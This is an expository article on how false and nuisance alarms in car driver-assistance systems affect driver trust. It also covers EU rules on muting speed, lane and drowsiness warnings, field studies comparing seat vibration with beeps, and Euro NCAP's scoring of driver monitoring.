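The later emergencies are a fairer comparison, because the same warning sounded for everyone who had a system. In the four emergencies that developed gradually, drivers who had experienced nuisance alarms braked more often than any other group. Those who had experienced false alarms slowed down less and swerved more often than drivers with either of the other systems. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.8 with nuisance alarms, 3.3 with the accurate system and 2.5 with false alarms.

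Drivers trusted a system that was right only 29% of the time at least as much as a perfect one, provided they could see why it had sounded. Lees and Lee's explanation is that an understandable alarm helps drivers learn how the system works, while a random one doesn't. A warning should therefore come with its reason, for example by highlighting the vehicle that triggered it.

The result probably makes nuisance alarms look better than they are, because half an hour is too short for irritation to build up. Lees and Lee expected frequent nuisance alarms to annoy drivers. In the fifth emergency, where a parked car suddenly pulled out, the type of system made no significant difference. Collisions were too rare to compare between systems.

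### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish two ways a warning system affects drivers. Compliance is the willingness to respond when a warning sounds. Reliance is the willingness to depend on the system to report threats, so the driver relaxes while it is silent.

In the simplest account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. A driver who has had ten false collision warnings hesitates at the eleventh warning. A driver whose car gave no warning when a lorry stopped ahead watches the road more closely afterwards. Lower compliance is harmful whenever the warning is true, but lower reliance can improve safety.

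Drivers who stop believing a system's warnings probably also stop trusting its silence to mean that the road is safe. Song and Wolfe cite a simulator study in which drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system coped better than those with a perfect one when the system missed a critical situation. Maltz and Shinar, in *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, found something similar with 43 people who drove a simulator while doing a second task. The drivers still responded to the less reliable system's alarms by leaving a longer gap to the car ahead, while the more reliable versions led to overreliance.

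A miss can reduce reliance only if the driver notices it, and many misses go unnoticed. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied the dashboard symbol that shows drivers whether lane-keeping has detected the lane markings. They used about 11 hours of ordinary driving in 13 vehicle models from three manufacturers. They had no direct record of how visible the markings were, so they estimated visibility statistically from the symbol, the driver's steering and a separate camera system covering the same road.

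By that estimate, the symbol showed a loss of detection in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to make out. In half of the episodes where the separate system had low confidence, the symbol never changed. When this happened and the driver was hardly steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the symbol matched the separate system's output. Yang and colleagues consider this the case that most needs attention. The drivers may have been relying on the symbol, but poor markings could also make the car wander regardless of what the driver believed.

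### One false alarm, or twenty

Two experiments published in March 2026 tested how many false alarms it takes to change drivers' behaviour. Their answers are quite different.

*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) studied an alert for drivers to make way for an ambulance or police car approaching from behind. Eighty people drove a simulated motorway at 120 km/h and received three alerts, each about 18 seconds before the emergency vehicle was due to pass. One alert was false, and no vehicle came. Half the drivers got the false alert first and half got it second. The researchers measured how long each driver held up the emergency vehicle.

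| Group | Delay at first true alert | Delay at second true alert |
|---|---|---|
| False alert came first | 8.45 seconds | 3.95 seconds |
| True alert came first | 1.58 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

A single false alarm produced a large delay when it was the driver's only experience of the system. By the last alert, each driver had had one true and one false alert, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Weibull and colleagues conclude that the proportion of false alarms probably matters more than their order. If so, manufacturers should worry about a new owner's first week, when a couple of false alarms can easily be most of the warnings the driver has had. However, making way for an ambulance protects someone else, and drivers may forgive false alarms more readily when the warnings concern their own safety.

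Song and Wolfe showed drivers short dashcam clips on a large screen. In their first experiment, with 46 people, every clip contained a hazard, and the drivers had to report as fast as possible whether it was on the left or the right. Beeps made responses faster, even when they came a tenth of a second after the hazard began to appear. The earliest beeps, half a second before the hazard, shortened response times by about 0.4 seconds but lowered accuracy by roughly three percentage points.

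Their second experiment added false alarms. Half the clips now had no hazard, and 48 new participants heard beeps that were correct either 80% or 50% of the time. The beeps no longer helped people find hazards faster, even when 80% of them were correct.

This seems to contradict Weibull and colleagues' finding that drivers recovered from a false alarm after one true alert. Song and Wolfe suggest that their results may differ from those of earlier studies because of the number of false alarms. Their participants had at least 20 in one session, whereas several studies that found little effect had eight or fewer. Their participants also had nothing to do but watch a screen, and they located 93% of hazards correctly, so there was little room for a beep to help. A poor warning may still be useful to drivers who aren't looking, since distracted drivers in Lees and Lee's simulator released the accelerator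 sooner with any of the three warning systems than with none, including the one prone to false alarms.

Drivers can partly heed a warning. In *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, another simulator study, more than two-thirds of drivers took their foot off the accelerator after a false warning, but only about 6% braked. Lifting off has almost no downside if the warning is false and gains the driver a little time if it is true. Alarm fatigue could first appear when drivers stop taking this small precaution, a change that researchers who count only braking would miss.

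### Urgent sounds are often annoying

Sounds that are hard for drivers to miss also tend to be unpleasant. Weibull and colleagues note that a louder alert can seem more urgent but also more annoying. Vibration seems to avoid this problem to some extent. *Sound Effects on Physiological State and Behavior of Drivers* tested sounds played in a road tunnel, not in-car warnings. A siren made drivers more alert than the tunnel's ordinary noise did, but it was also the most uncomfortable of the five sounds.

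Drivers may find warnings annoying even when they consider them well timed. *TriDrive* (2026) describes a research system that uses data on the driver, the car and the road to decide when to warn. In a small trial, participants compared it with the driver monitoring in openpilot, an existing driver-assistance system. Of the twelve people who rated the timing of both, eight preferred TriDrive's and four rated them equal. Yet six of the twelve who rated annoyance found TriDrive more annoying, and none found it less so. Some complained of frequent warnings, a loud sound or not knowing what a warning was about. The trial was too small for firm conclusions.

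Replacing the sound with a light can also slow drivers' responses. In the ambulance experiment, drivers who saw a written message held up the emergency vehicle for an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for those who heard the same words.

The EU's ISA rules are meant to keep the audible warning proportionate. According to EUR-Lex, the warning must start after three seconds if the driver is 30% or more above the perceived limit, and after six seconds if the driver is only just above it. The sound may vary with how far the driver is over the limit. It must stop after five seconds at most, "in order to minimise driver annoyance", even if the driver is still speeding.

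ISA can also make a noise when the driver isn't speeding. If the car displays the speed limit all the time, the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021) requires a "subtle and not-annoying" sound whenever the perceived limit changes. Manufacturers may let drivers change the volume of this sound or turn it off permanently, which they can't do with the speeding warning. A driver who hates "the ISA beep" may be hearing this sound and could turn it off for good.

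### Several systems warning at once

Laboratory research usually tests one warning at a time, but a new European car has at least five systems that can warn the driver. If their warnings sound alike, drivers can't learn which ones to believe. Suppose a driver hears 200 speed warnings, 30 lane warnings and 2 collision warnings in a month. Even if both collision warnings are correct, they make up less than 1% of the sounds. If collision warnings had a distinctive sound, the driver could keep trusting them however unreliable the other two systems were.

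The ISA rules partly address this by requiring the speed warning to be "unique and easily recognisable". Manufacturers may, but need not, suspend it while the car gives a more critical warning, such as one about a collision. They must also show that the car presents all applicable warnings appropriately, but the clause sets no limit on how many sounds a driver may hear in an hour.

The number of alarms matters partly because dealing with each one takes attention away from driving. Weibull and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people performed a demanding manual task while alarms of varying reliability went off. They responded worse to alarms when the main task was harder and when alarms came more often. Most people adjusted how often they responded to how reliable the alarms were, but a few answered every alarm and one answered none. People who use such all-or-nothing strategies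 have said that doing so leaves the most attention for the main task. On that view, ignoring every chime in heavy traffic is a fairly sensible choice, except when a chime warns of real danger.

### What 90% accuracy means for speed warnings

The ISA rules include a minimum accuracy. The car must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80% on each of three road types: urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways or similar. The calculation is

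accuracy = (distance with the correct limit / total distance counted) × 100%

The test route is normally 400 km long, with at least a quarter on each road type and at least 15% driven in darkness. The manufacturer, the test house and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand.

The requirement does not apply in some of the hardest cases: where signs are damaged or covered, or in fog, heavy rain, snow or blinding sun. The car may also ignore conditions that change the national limit, such as the weather or the time of day, and assume the most common case. If a country has a lower motorway limit in the rain, a car that displays the dry-weather limit on a wet day therefore counts as correct.

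On a 40 km commute, 90% accuracy means up to 4 km with the wrong speed limit. If the commute is entirely in town, where the minimum accuracy is 80%, it could be 8 km. The irritation depends mostly on how the errors are spread out, which the percentage doesn't measure.

A car that reads the speed limit correctly for 90% of a 40 km drive can give one false warning or twenty, depending on how its errors are spread. If a driver keeps to an 80 km/h limit and the car misreads it as 50, the car is at 160% of the perceived limit, so the chime must start after three seconds, or about 67 metres. One 4 km error causes one chime of at most five seconds. Twenty 200-metre errors cause twenty chimes, because the system is ready to warn again each time the perceived limit drops.

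The accuracy figure also combines limits read too low, which cause false alarms, with limits read too high, which cause missed warnings.

Speeding is much more common than collisions, so the base-rate problem is much milder for ISA. Suppose a driver exceeds the limit on 20% of road stretches, and the car warns on 90% of those and on 5% of the rest. By the same formula, 82% of the warnings are true. Many of these will still be nuisance alarms, because a driver doing 54 km/h in a 50 km/h zone often knows it. The Commission lets manufacturers allow a tolerance of up to 3% before the warning, which is only 1.5 km/h at a limit of 50 km/h. A wider tolerance would remove many needless warnings, but would also leave more real speeding without a warning.

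Accuracy may get worse as a car ages. Manufacturers must keep it at the required level for 14 years, but they have to provide free map updates for only the first seven. An owner who doesn't pay for updates after that may get more false alarms every year as speed limits change.

### Independent road tests

Thatcham's test of three cars on British roads gives an idea of how many errors drivers encounter. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for each car. The last column below applies them to a hypothetical commute with 20 speed limit changes.

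| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit | Errors in 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | About 5 |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | 3 to 4 |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | About 2 |

Over 440 commutes a year, the MG would misread the speed limit about 2,260 times and the BMW about 850 times. Not all of these errors would cause a chime, since some overstate the limit and some drivers would be below even the wrong limit.

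The MG was wrong after 26% of changes but over only 9% of the distance, so its errors must have been about a third as long as the average stretch between changes. Either they happened on short stretches or the car corrected itself partway. This is close to the pattern of many short errors in the commuting example, which produces the most chimes for a given accuracy.

Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham disregarded delays of up to two seconds, the time the regulation allows a car to recognise a sign. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5, 15 or 100 mph. These errors should be the easiest to fix, because software can reject any number that is not a legal limit in the country. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports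 that a car can brake or accelerate harshly if its adaptive cruise control follows such a reading.

Thatcham's Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90% where the limit changes. Only the BMW would have passed, and barely. Al-Ani also said that the errors are exactly why people turn the system off, but this is an informed opinion, because the test measured only the cars. The sample was also small, with three cars tested on British roads, although Autocar reports that their systems represent about 10% of those in new cars. EU approval tests have to take place inside the EU, where a car's maps and sign recognition might perform better or worse.

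More evidence should come from Euro NCAP, which is introducing test drives of around 1,200 miles in at least three European countries. Its earlier test covered about 60 miles of mixed roads plus a test track, and it rated speed assistance as "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, whose rating also covered the i5. If Euro NCAP publishes the number of errors per change of speed limit, buyers will be able to compare cars by errors they will notice when driving.

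### From the laboratory to the road

Sceptics can argue that the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people ignore true ones, is weaker outside the laboratory. Experiments give participants more warnings in half an hour than many drivers get in months. In Lees and Lee's experiment, drivers with false or nuisance alarms heard 17 in 27 minutes, while drivers in the field test heard about one per 100 miles. Participants in a simulator also risk nothing by ignoring a warning.

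Some evidence supports this view. Song and Wolfe cite crash data showing fewer crashes in cars with forward collision warning, and an on-road study in which the warnings made drivers react faster when they were too close to the car ahead. Many of the drivers in the crash data must have received needless warnings for months or years, and the system still helped. But a warning could reduce crashes even if half of all drivers ignored it, so these data don't show how much more the system would have helped with fewer false alarms.

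Forward collision warning is also an easy case because it rarely sounds. Whether drivers will keep heeding ISA warnings depends on why they stop responding. If they stop because too high a proportion of warnings are false, as Weibull and colleagues suggest, they may continue to heed ISA fairly well, since most of its warnings are probably true. If they stop because there are too many warnings, as Song and Wolfe's results suggest, ISA is the system they are most likely to ignore. Researchers could test this by following new owners of cars with different warning error rates for six months and recording how soon they slow down after a chime.

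Hospitals have experience with alarms over much longer periods. Bedside monitors sound very often, usually for nothing that needs treatment, and staff can become slow to respond or stop noticing. So drivers, who have less training and usually less at stake in each alarm, could plausibly also tune out a sound they hear every day.

The hospital findings are weak evidence of how quickly this would happen in a car, or how far it would go. A nurse may be caring for several patients and have to walk to another room to check an alarm, so each false one takes real effort, whereas a driver can check most warnings with a glance through the windscreen. But a driver may have only a second or two to respond before a collision, while a nurse often has a minute or more, so even a slight hesitation by the driver can matter.

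## Muting the sound while the function stays on

The European Parliament and Council made AEB and ELK easier to mute than to switch off, so that drivers who only want to silence the warnings don't switch off the braking or steering too.

Offering a mute works only if drivers find it before the off switch. Neither the legislators nor the Commission defined "easily", so a manufacturer could put the mute on the steering wheel or several pages into a menu. The approval tests for ELK cover the off switch, its dashboard light and the reset at restart, but not the mute.

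### Where the mute acts

A camera detects the lane markings and measures the car's distance from them. Software then decides whether the car is leaving its lane and whether the driver intends to. If the departure seems unintended, the software uses the steering or brakes to correct the car's path. It also warns the driver through a dashboard light, loudspeaker or vibration motor.

Muting the sound blocks only the command to the loudspeaker, whereas switching the function off also blocks the steering commands and all other warnings. The camera may keep running for other systems even when the function is off.

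If a car with ELK's sound muted drifts over a solid line at 100 km/h, the steering still brings it back. The driver feels the wheel move, and a light on the dashboard shows why. The European Commission requires this light at every correction, for at least one second or as long as the correction lasts, whichever is longer.

| System | Still active after muting | Still active after switch-off |
|---|---|---|
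| AEB | Braking, and any visual or haptic collision warning | Nothing |
| ELK | Steering correction and its light, and any visual or haptic lane warning | Nothing after a full switch-off; after a partial one, whatever the driver kept |
| Lane departure warning without steering | Any visual or haptic warning | Nothing |
| ISA that warns by sound | Speed limit display and flashing light, if the manufacturer offers this kind of mute | Speed limit display, if the manufacturer keeps it on |
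| ISA that limits speed | Speed control and speed limit display | Speed limit display, if the manufacturer keeps it on |

A driver who mutes the sound loses little if the system also brakes or steers, but much more if the system mainly works by sounding a warning.

### What remains of a muted lane warning

Under the ELK rules, muting the lane departure warning must not deactivate either the warning system or the steering correction. What the driver still notices depends on how the manufacturer chose to give the warning. The Commission accepts any two of light, sound and vibration, or a single sound or vibration that indicates the direction of the drift, such as a beep from the left-hand speaker. Muting has a different effect on each design:

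- With a light and a vibration, there is no lane departure sound to mute.
- With a light and a sound, the light remains.
- With a directional sound alone, no lane departure warning remains.

In the last design, a muted car would still correct its path at solid lines but might do nothing at dashed lines, where the Commission requires only a warning. An approval authority could reasonably object that this kind of muting effectively deactivates the warning.

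Manufacturers can avoid the problem because the Commission counts a steering correction as a haptic warning. At a solid line, a steering correction and a flashing light are therefore enough without a beep.

The rules are less clear on whether the mute may also silence ELK's other alarms, which sound when a correction lasts more than ten seconds or when the car corrects itself repeatedly without steering from the driver. The Commission's muting clause mentions only the lane departure sound, whereas Article 7(4) refers to "audible warnings" in general. Keeping these alarms audible would be safer, since the driver may be asleep and miss a warning light. But Article 7(4) is part of the framework law, which ranks above the Commission's rules, so a manufacturer that keeps the alarms audible may be taking a legal risk.

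The rules also leave open whether the sound has to come back at the next start. The Commission requires the "full ELKS function" to return, and the framework law requires "normal operation mode", but a muted system could arguably satisfy both. If the mute can last, a driver who hates the beep can silence it once and keep the steering correction for years. If it resets, the driver has to press something at every start anyway, and has less reason to choose the mute over the off switch. But a lasting mute would be worse for other people who drive the car, because they might rely on a beep that has been muted.

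### ISA's four kinds of feedback

The European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* lists four kinds of feedback manufacturers can choose from: a sound, a vibration, resistance in the accelerator pedal, and speed control. The European Commission set the timing for each. The durations below apply when a driver keeps speeding.

| Feedback | When it starts | How long it lasts |
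|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then a sound | Light within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 seconds | Sound for 3 to 5 seconds, light for at least 5 seconds more |
| Flashing light, then a vibrating or stiffer pedal | Light within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 seconds | Pedal for 10 to 12 seconds, light for at least 5 seconds more |
| Pedal resistance alone | Within 1.5 seconds | 15 to 20 seconds |
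| Speed control | Within 1.5 seconds | Until the driver overrides it |

The Commission calls the first two kinds "cascaded" because the light comes first and the sound or vibration follows only if the driver doesn't slow down. A driver just over the limit sees the light for at least 4.5 seconds before the chime is due. The chime must stop at once if the driver brakes or fully releases the accelerator.

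The Commission prohibits pedal warnings in cars without speed control while cruise control is holding the speed, because drivers can't feel them with their foot off the pedal. The car must either slow down by itself or use the light and the sound. Someone who chose a car with a vibrating pedal to avoid the beeping may still hear it on the motorway.

For AEB and ELK, the driver is entitled to a mute. For ISA, the Commission left it to the manufacturer, which may offer either of two kinds:

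- a silent mode, in which the light still flashes but the sound or vibration stays off;
- a button that ends a single warning.

The button is of little use in a car that chimes, because the chime stops within five seconds anyway. It is more useful with pedal resistance, which can last 20 seconds. Most drivers annoyed by the chime would want the silent mode, but if the manufacturer leaves it out, drivers can stop the chime only by switching off the whole warning, including the flashing light.

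The Commission treats the silent mode as a partial switch-off, so the sound returns at the next start. Manufacturers may have it return only if someone has opened the driver's door, so a driver who stalls or briefly turns the car off without getting out would not have to mute it again. A signal lasting at least ten seconds must confirm a partial switch-off, whereas a full switch-off requires a constant light. Turning the sound back on must not take more actions than turning it off.

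### Turning off drowsiness warnings

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), drivers can't switch off the drowsiness system, but manufacturers may let them turn off its warnings, including the light as well as the sound.

Turning off these warnings has almost the same practical effect as switching off the system. The system doesn't brake or steer, so without warnings it can't help a driver who is falling asleep. The Commission gives turning off the warnings as an example of when the system deactivates itself.

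Muting only the sound of a drowsiness warning would also remove most of its benefit, because a driver whose eyes are closing may easily miss a dashboard light. The system must warn a driver who reaches level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point scale on which 8 means "sleepy, some effort to keep awake".

The system and its warnings turn back on each time the car starts, although manufacturers may make this depend on whether the driver's door has opened or on how long the car was off, up to 15 minutes. The reset helps least on long drives without a stop. According to the Commission, fatigue reduces drivers' alertness mostly on these drives.

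The draft rule on distraction warnings, published by the Council of the EU, was more permissive. It allowed the driver to turn off either the warning or the whole system.

### Beeps or a vibrating seat

Manufacturers can also make muting unnecessary by replacing the sound with something less irritating. Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016) ran the largest test of this, reported in *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*. They collected data for about a year from 1,958 General Motors cars whose owners had agreed to take part. The cars sent their settings and details of each warning through OnStar, GM's built-in data connection, so the owners drove as usual and could switch the systems off.

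The two Cadillac models in the study let drivers choose between beeps and seat pulses, and drivers chose the pulses 90% of the time. The Chevrolet Equinox had only beeps.

| | Cadillac with vibrating seat | Chevrolet with beeps |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning switched off | 38% of driving time | 71% of driving time |
| Forward collision warning switched off | 6% | 17% |
| Collision warning set to its earliest timing | 72% | 49% |

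The earliest timing produces the most warnings, so the last row suggests that drivers tolerate more warnings when they feel them than when they hear them.

Drivers probably disliked the lane warning so much partly because it came so often. With the system on, the median rate was 37 lane warnings per 100 miles, compared with about one urgent collision warning at the earliest setting. The share of driving with lane warnings off also rose until the cars had covered about 10,000 miles, roughly a year's driving, so a short trial would have underestimated how many drivers eventually stopped using them.

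Flannagan and colleagues conclude that the seat clearly increases acceptance. The comparison between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cadillac and Chevrolet buyers may differ in age, income or the roads they use, and the Cadillac figures come from drivers who had chosen the seat themselves. The 90% preference for the seat is better evidence, because those drivers had both options in the same car. IIHS's dealership studies also support the conclusion, as they too found vibrating systems switched on more often.

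If the whole difference did come from the type of warning, the seat could be much less effective than the beep and still prevent as many crashes. Drivers had the lane warning on for 62% of the time with the seat and 29% with beeps. The seat would break even if each vibration were

29 / 62 = 47%

as effective as a beep. For the collision warning, the figures are 94% and 83%, so the vibration would have to be at least 88% as effective. Replacing the beep is therefore an easy decision for lane warnings, but for collision warnings even a modest loss of effectiveness could cancel the gain.

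The field test doesn't establish how effective the vibration was, because its main response-time results compare cars with the collision warning on and off. The system recorded when it would have warned even in cars where the driver had turned the warning off. When the car ahead was slowing or stopped, drivers braked about 0.07 seconds later without the warning than with it at the earliest setting. At 70 mph, a car travels about two metres in that time. The average difference is small probably because most drivers were already watching the road, and it reveals little about the few who weren't.

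### Sound, vibration and resistance in ISA

Drivers don't always prefer vibration to sound. In *ISA Interface Study* (Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues, 2020), 30 drivers tried five kinds of ISA in a simulator at the University of Leeds. They drove the same 14 km route each time, while phone messages gave them reasons to hurry, such as a delivery driver nearing their house who needed a signature. They couldn't switch ISA off. After each drive they rated how annoying the system was, from −50 (very pleasant) to +50 (very annoying), first as if alone and then as if they had a passenger. They also rated their frustration from 0 to 100, and the average without ISA was 40.

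| Feedback | Annoyance when alone | Annoyance with a passenger | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beeps | 15.5 | 24.4 | 55.4 |
| Vibrating pedal | 22.3 | 23.3 | 64.5 |
| Pedal resistance | 3.2 | −1.5 | 43.5 |
| Speed control with vibrating pedal | 9.6 | 9.0 | 47.6 |
| Speed control alone | −3.5 | −13.3 | 37.4 |

The vibrating pedal did about as badly as the beeps, which seems to contradict the General Motors result. The results probably differ because the pedal vibrated for as long as the driver was speeding, while the seat pulsed when the car crossed a line. Carsten and colleagues also suggest that drivers found it hard to control the pedal precisely enough to stop the vibration.

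Beeps became significantly more annoying when drivers imagined a passenger, presumably because the passenger would hear that they were speeding. Speed control became more pleasant, since a passenger wouldn't notice it. A mute could therefore appeal even to drivers who don't mind the sound itself.

None of the five systems lowered average speed significantly over the whole route. The vibrating pedal came closest, with significant reductions in the 30 and 40 mph zones, while the beeps lowered speed significantly only in the 30 mph zones. The drivers mostly kept to the limits even without ISA, so there was little speeding to reduce.

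The experiment also used a harsher sound warning than the one in the EU rules. The beeps repeated every five seconds until the driver slowed down, and the vibration had no time limit, whereas the EU versions stop after 5 and 12 seconds. Drivers might have given better ratings to a short chime that followed a warning light.

ETSC commissioned the study and used it to argue against sound warnings in its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)*. ETSC objected that nobody had tested cascaded sound warnings, and cited a survey by the carmakers' association ACEA which found that drivers would be 90% likely to switch off a system that used sound. It wanted to allow only pedal resistance and speed control, each with a light.

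The European Commission kept all four feedback options, arguing that some vehicles can't use every kind for technical reasons and that the permitted kinds should be "comparably safe and effective". The Leeds results cast doubt on whether they are comparable, at least in driver acceptance. Most manufacturers nevertheless chose the sound, probably because a loudspeaker costs less than a pedal that can resist the driver's foot. The Commission wanted the options assessed by the end of 2025, ahead of the wider evaluation in 2027. The manufacturers' reports on ISA use should at least show whether drivers leave pedal resistance on more often than a chime.

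The systems drivers expect to accept can differ from those they prefer after trying them. In a 2025 IIHS survey, more than 60% of American drivers said they would accept audible and visual speed warnings, and only about half would accept a system that actively slowed the car. Yet IIHS found audible speed warnings switched on in only 14% of the cars it checked. The drivers in Leeds, who had used both types of system, ranked active slowing above warnings.

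### When the system only warns

In a car that chimes about speeding but never limits the speed, muting the chime removes most of what the driver notices. According to NHTSA, the benefit of a warning system depends directly on how well it draws the driver's attention. But ETSC notes that drivers switch off a system if its warning is effective but very annoying, and the warning then has no effect.

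Whether a mute helps depends on what drivers would do without one. Suppose that, among drivers who use the mute, the chime and light together would prevent 10 speeding crashes and the light alone would prevent 3. If all of these drivers would otherwise have switched ISA off, the mute prevents 3 crashes. If they would all have left the chime on, the mute leads to 7 more crashes. The mute therefore reduces crashes overall only if more than 70% of them would otherwise have switched ISA off.

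The condition is much easier to meet for ELK. If the steering correction and light prevent 8 of the 10 crashes without any sound, the mute is worthwhile once 20% of its users would otherwise have switched the system off. These figures are invented, but the difference between ELK and ISA is real and may explain why the law guarantees a mute for ELK and leaves it optional for ISA.

ACEA's survey suggests that ISA could meet even the stricter condition, but a survey of intentions is weak evidence, and carmakers had an interest in the result. *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026), an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, cites an estimate used by ETSC that widespread ISA could eventually reduce road deaths in the EU by 20%, even if drivers can override it. A flashing light is unlikely to achieve a reduction close to that.

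How effective a light is also depends on how quickly the driver has to react. A driver doing 54 km/h in a 50 zone who notices the light after ten seconds has travelled 150 metres slightly too fast, usually without consequence. The light has to be in or next to the speed limit display, which is in the driver's direct field of view, so drivers who check their speed regularly have a fair chance of seeing it.

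A lane departure leaves much less time. The ELK rules require a warning by the time the tyre is 30 centimetres over the line. If the car is drifting sideways at half a metre per second and the driver looks at a phone for two seconds after that point, the tyre will be 1.3 metres over the line, which on a narrow road may put the car in front of an oncoming truck. A beep or a vibration could alert the driver straight away, but a light works only if the driver looks up. In the ambulance experiment by Weibull and colleagues, where drivers had many seconds to react, they also responded more slowly to a written message than to the same words spoken aloud.

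Truck drivers are more exposed to this problem than car drivers, because their vehicles must have lane departure warning but not ELK. If the warning consists of a light and a sound, a driver who mutes the sound has only the light left. A vibrating seat would be a better fallback than the light, and the driver would have less reason to turn it off because other people in the cab barely notice it.

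### Drivers with hearing loss

A deaf driver is in much the same position as one who has muted every system, but without having chosen it. This driver only ever gets what the car still provides with the sound off.

The EU rules protect deaf drivers unevenly. ISA never depends on sound alone, because it must provide a flashing light, a warning through the pedal, or speed control. AEB and ELK still brake and steer. But the ELK rules allow a directional sound as the only lane departure warning, so a deaf driver in such a car would get no warning when crossing a dashed line. Requiring at least one warning that doesn't depend on hearing would fix this, and would also ensure that drivers who mute the sound still get a warning.

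Partial hearing loss is more common than deafness and harder to design for. In older people it usually affects high-pitched sounds first. The Commission requires most of the sound of the drowsiness warning to fall between 200 and 8,000 hertz and between 50 and 90 decibels. A manufacturer could comply with a 6,000-hertz beep that many older drivers would hardly hear over road noise. A lower tone would reach more of them without being any louder. Raising the volume would also help, but it would give everyone else in the car more reason to mute the warning.

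## Adjusting warnings to the driver's attention

Muting a lane warning silences it for at least the rest of the drive. This spares the driver a beep at every leftover white line in roadworks, but it also means they get no warning if they read a message twenty minutes later and drift towards the verge.

A car with a camera facing the driver can warn later than usual, or not at all, when the driver is watching the road, and can warn and brake earlier when the driver is looking at a phone.

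The camera usually uses infrared, so it also works at night. Software finds the driver's head and eyes in the picture, estimates the direction of gaze and checks whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror, the touchscreen or something else. If the driver looks away from the road for longer than a threshold time, the software classifies the driver as distracted, and AEB and lane-keeping switch to more sensitive settings.

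An attentive driver should lose little from a later warning, because even the full collision warning barely sped up drivers' braking in the General Motors field test. Adriano Palao, who manages assistance technology at Euro NCAP, goes further in Autocar's *The end of bings and bongs?*, calling lane-keeping "absolutely useless" when he is in control of the car.

### What Euro NCAP rewards

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, offers up to 25 points for driver monitoring. Fifteen of these are for detecting distraction, which can take two forms:

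- **Long distraction:** a single look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds.
- **Short distraction:** repeated glances away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds. It ends only when the driver has watched the road long enough to take in the situation.

A driver who reads a phone in five two-second glances within half a minute counts as distracted, even though no single glance was long. Euro NCAP scores phone use separately from other repeated glances.

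Manufacturers can earn points both for warning the driver and for making other systems more sensitive:

| Type of distraction | Warning | Earlier collision warning or AEB | Adjusted lane support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long look at something unrelated to driving | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Long look at mirrors or instruments | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Repeated glances unrelated to driving | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3 |
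| Repeated glances related to driving | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Phone use | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| All distraction | 5.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 15 |

A car earns no points for warning a driver who checks the mirrors. According to this table, a manufacturer could earn 9.5 of the 15 points by adjusting the other systems, without any distraction warning.

For those points, the collision warning or AEB must act at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. Euro NCAP's reason is that distracted drivers take longer to react, but it cites no measurements for the figure. Even 0.2 seconds can prevent a collision. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped van at 50 km/h, and AEB starts braking 9 metres away, immediately reaching its full deceleration of 9 metres per second squared. The car hits the van at 20 km/h. If AEB starts 0.2 seconds earlier, the car has another 2.8 metres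 and stops about a metre short of the van.

The more sensitive warning setting must begin within one second of the driver looking away. After a short glance away, it may end once the driver has watched the road for one second. Drivers should hardly notice these changes unless something goes wrong during the glance.

Euro NCAP also wants lane support to be less sensitive when drivers are attentive, and manufacturers may suppress the warning and the correction completely. But EU law requires emergency lane keeping (ELK) to correct an unintended departure across a solid line. Manufacturers therefore probably have the most freedom with routine lane-keeping, which the law doesn't require and many drivers dislike.

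### Muting after the first warning

Driver monitoring has to be on at the start of every journey to earn any points, and a single brief press of a button must not switch it off. Drivers also can't adjust how sensitively the car detects distraction.

Euro NCAP allows a form of muting in cars that both warn the driver and adjust their other systems. Once the driver has acknowledged the first distraction warning, the manufacturer may suppress further ones until the next journey. The protocol doesn't define acknowledgement, which might mean pressing a button or perhaps just looking back at the road.

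Silencing these warnings removes less protection than silencing a system that only warns, because AEB still acts earlier whenever the driver looks away. But a driver who acknowledges one warning when leaving home and then reads messages for an hour may get no further warnings.

### Drivers who don't respond

The other ten points are for detecting drowsiness, sleep, impairment by alcohol or drugs, and unresponsiveness. Euro NCAP treats closed eyes as a microsleep after one to two seconds and as sleep after three. If the eyes stay closed for six seconds, or the driver doesn't look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning, the car may classify the driver as unresponsive. To earn the two points for unresponsiveness, the car must then slow down and steer to a safe stop, or at least slow to below 10 km/h.

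Detecting closed eyes could help a car distinguish an incapacitated driver from one who is deliberately overriding it. But the emergency function ends when the driver responds, so manufacturers still have to decide whether a push on the steering wheel counts as a response.

### The EU's distraction warning

The EU requires a distraction warning under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) but doesn't link it to AEB or ELK. A background report for the European Commission explains that the rule focuses on where drivers look because activities that take their eyes off the road, such as texting, appear to be the most dangerous.

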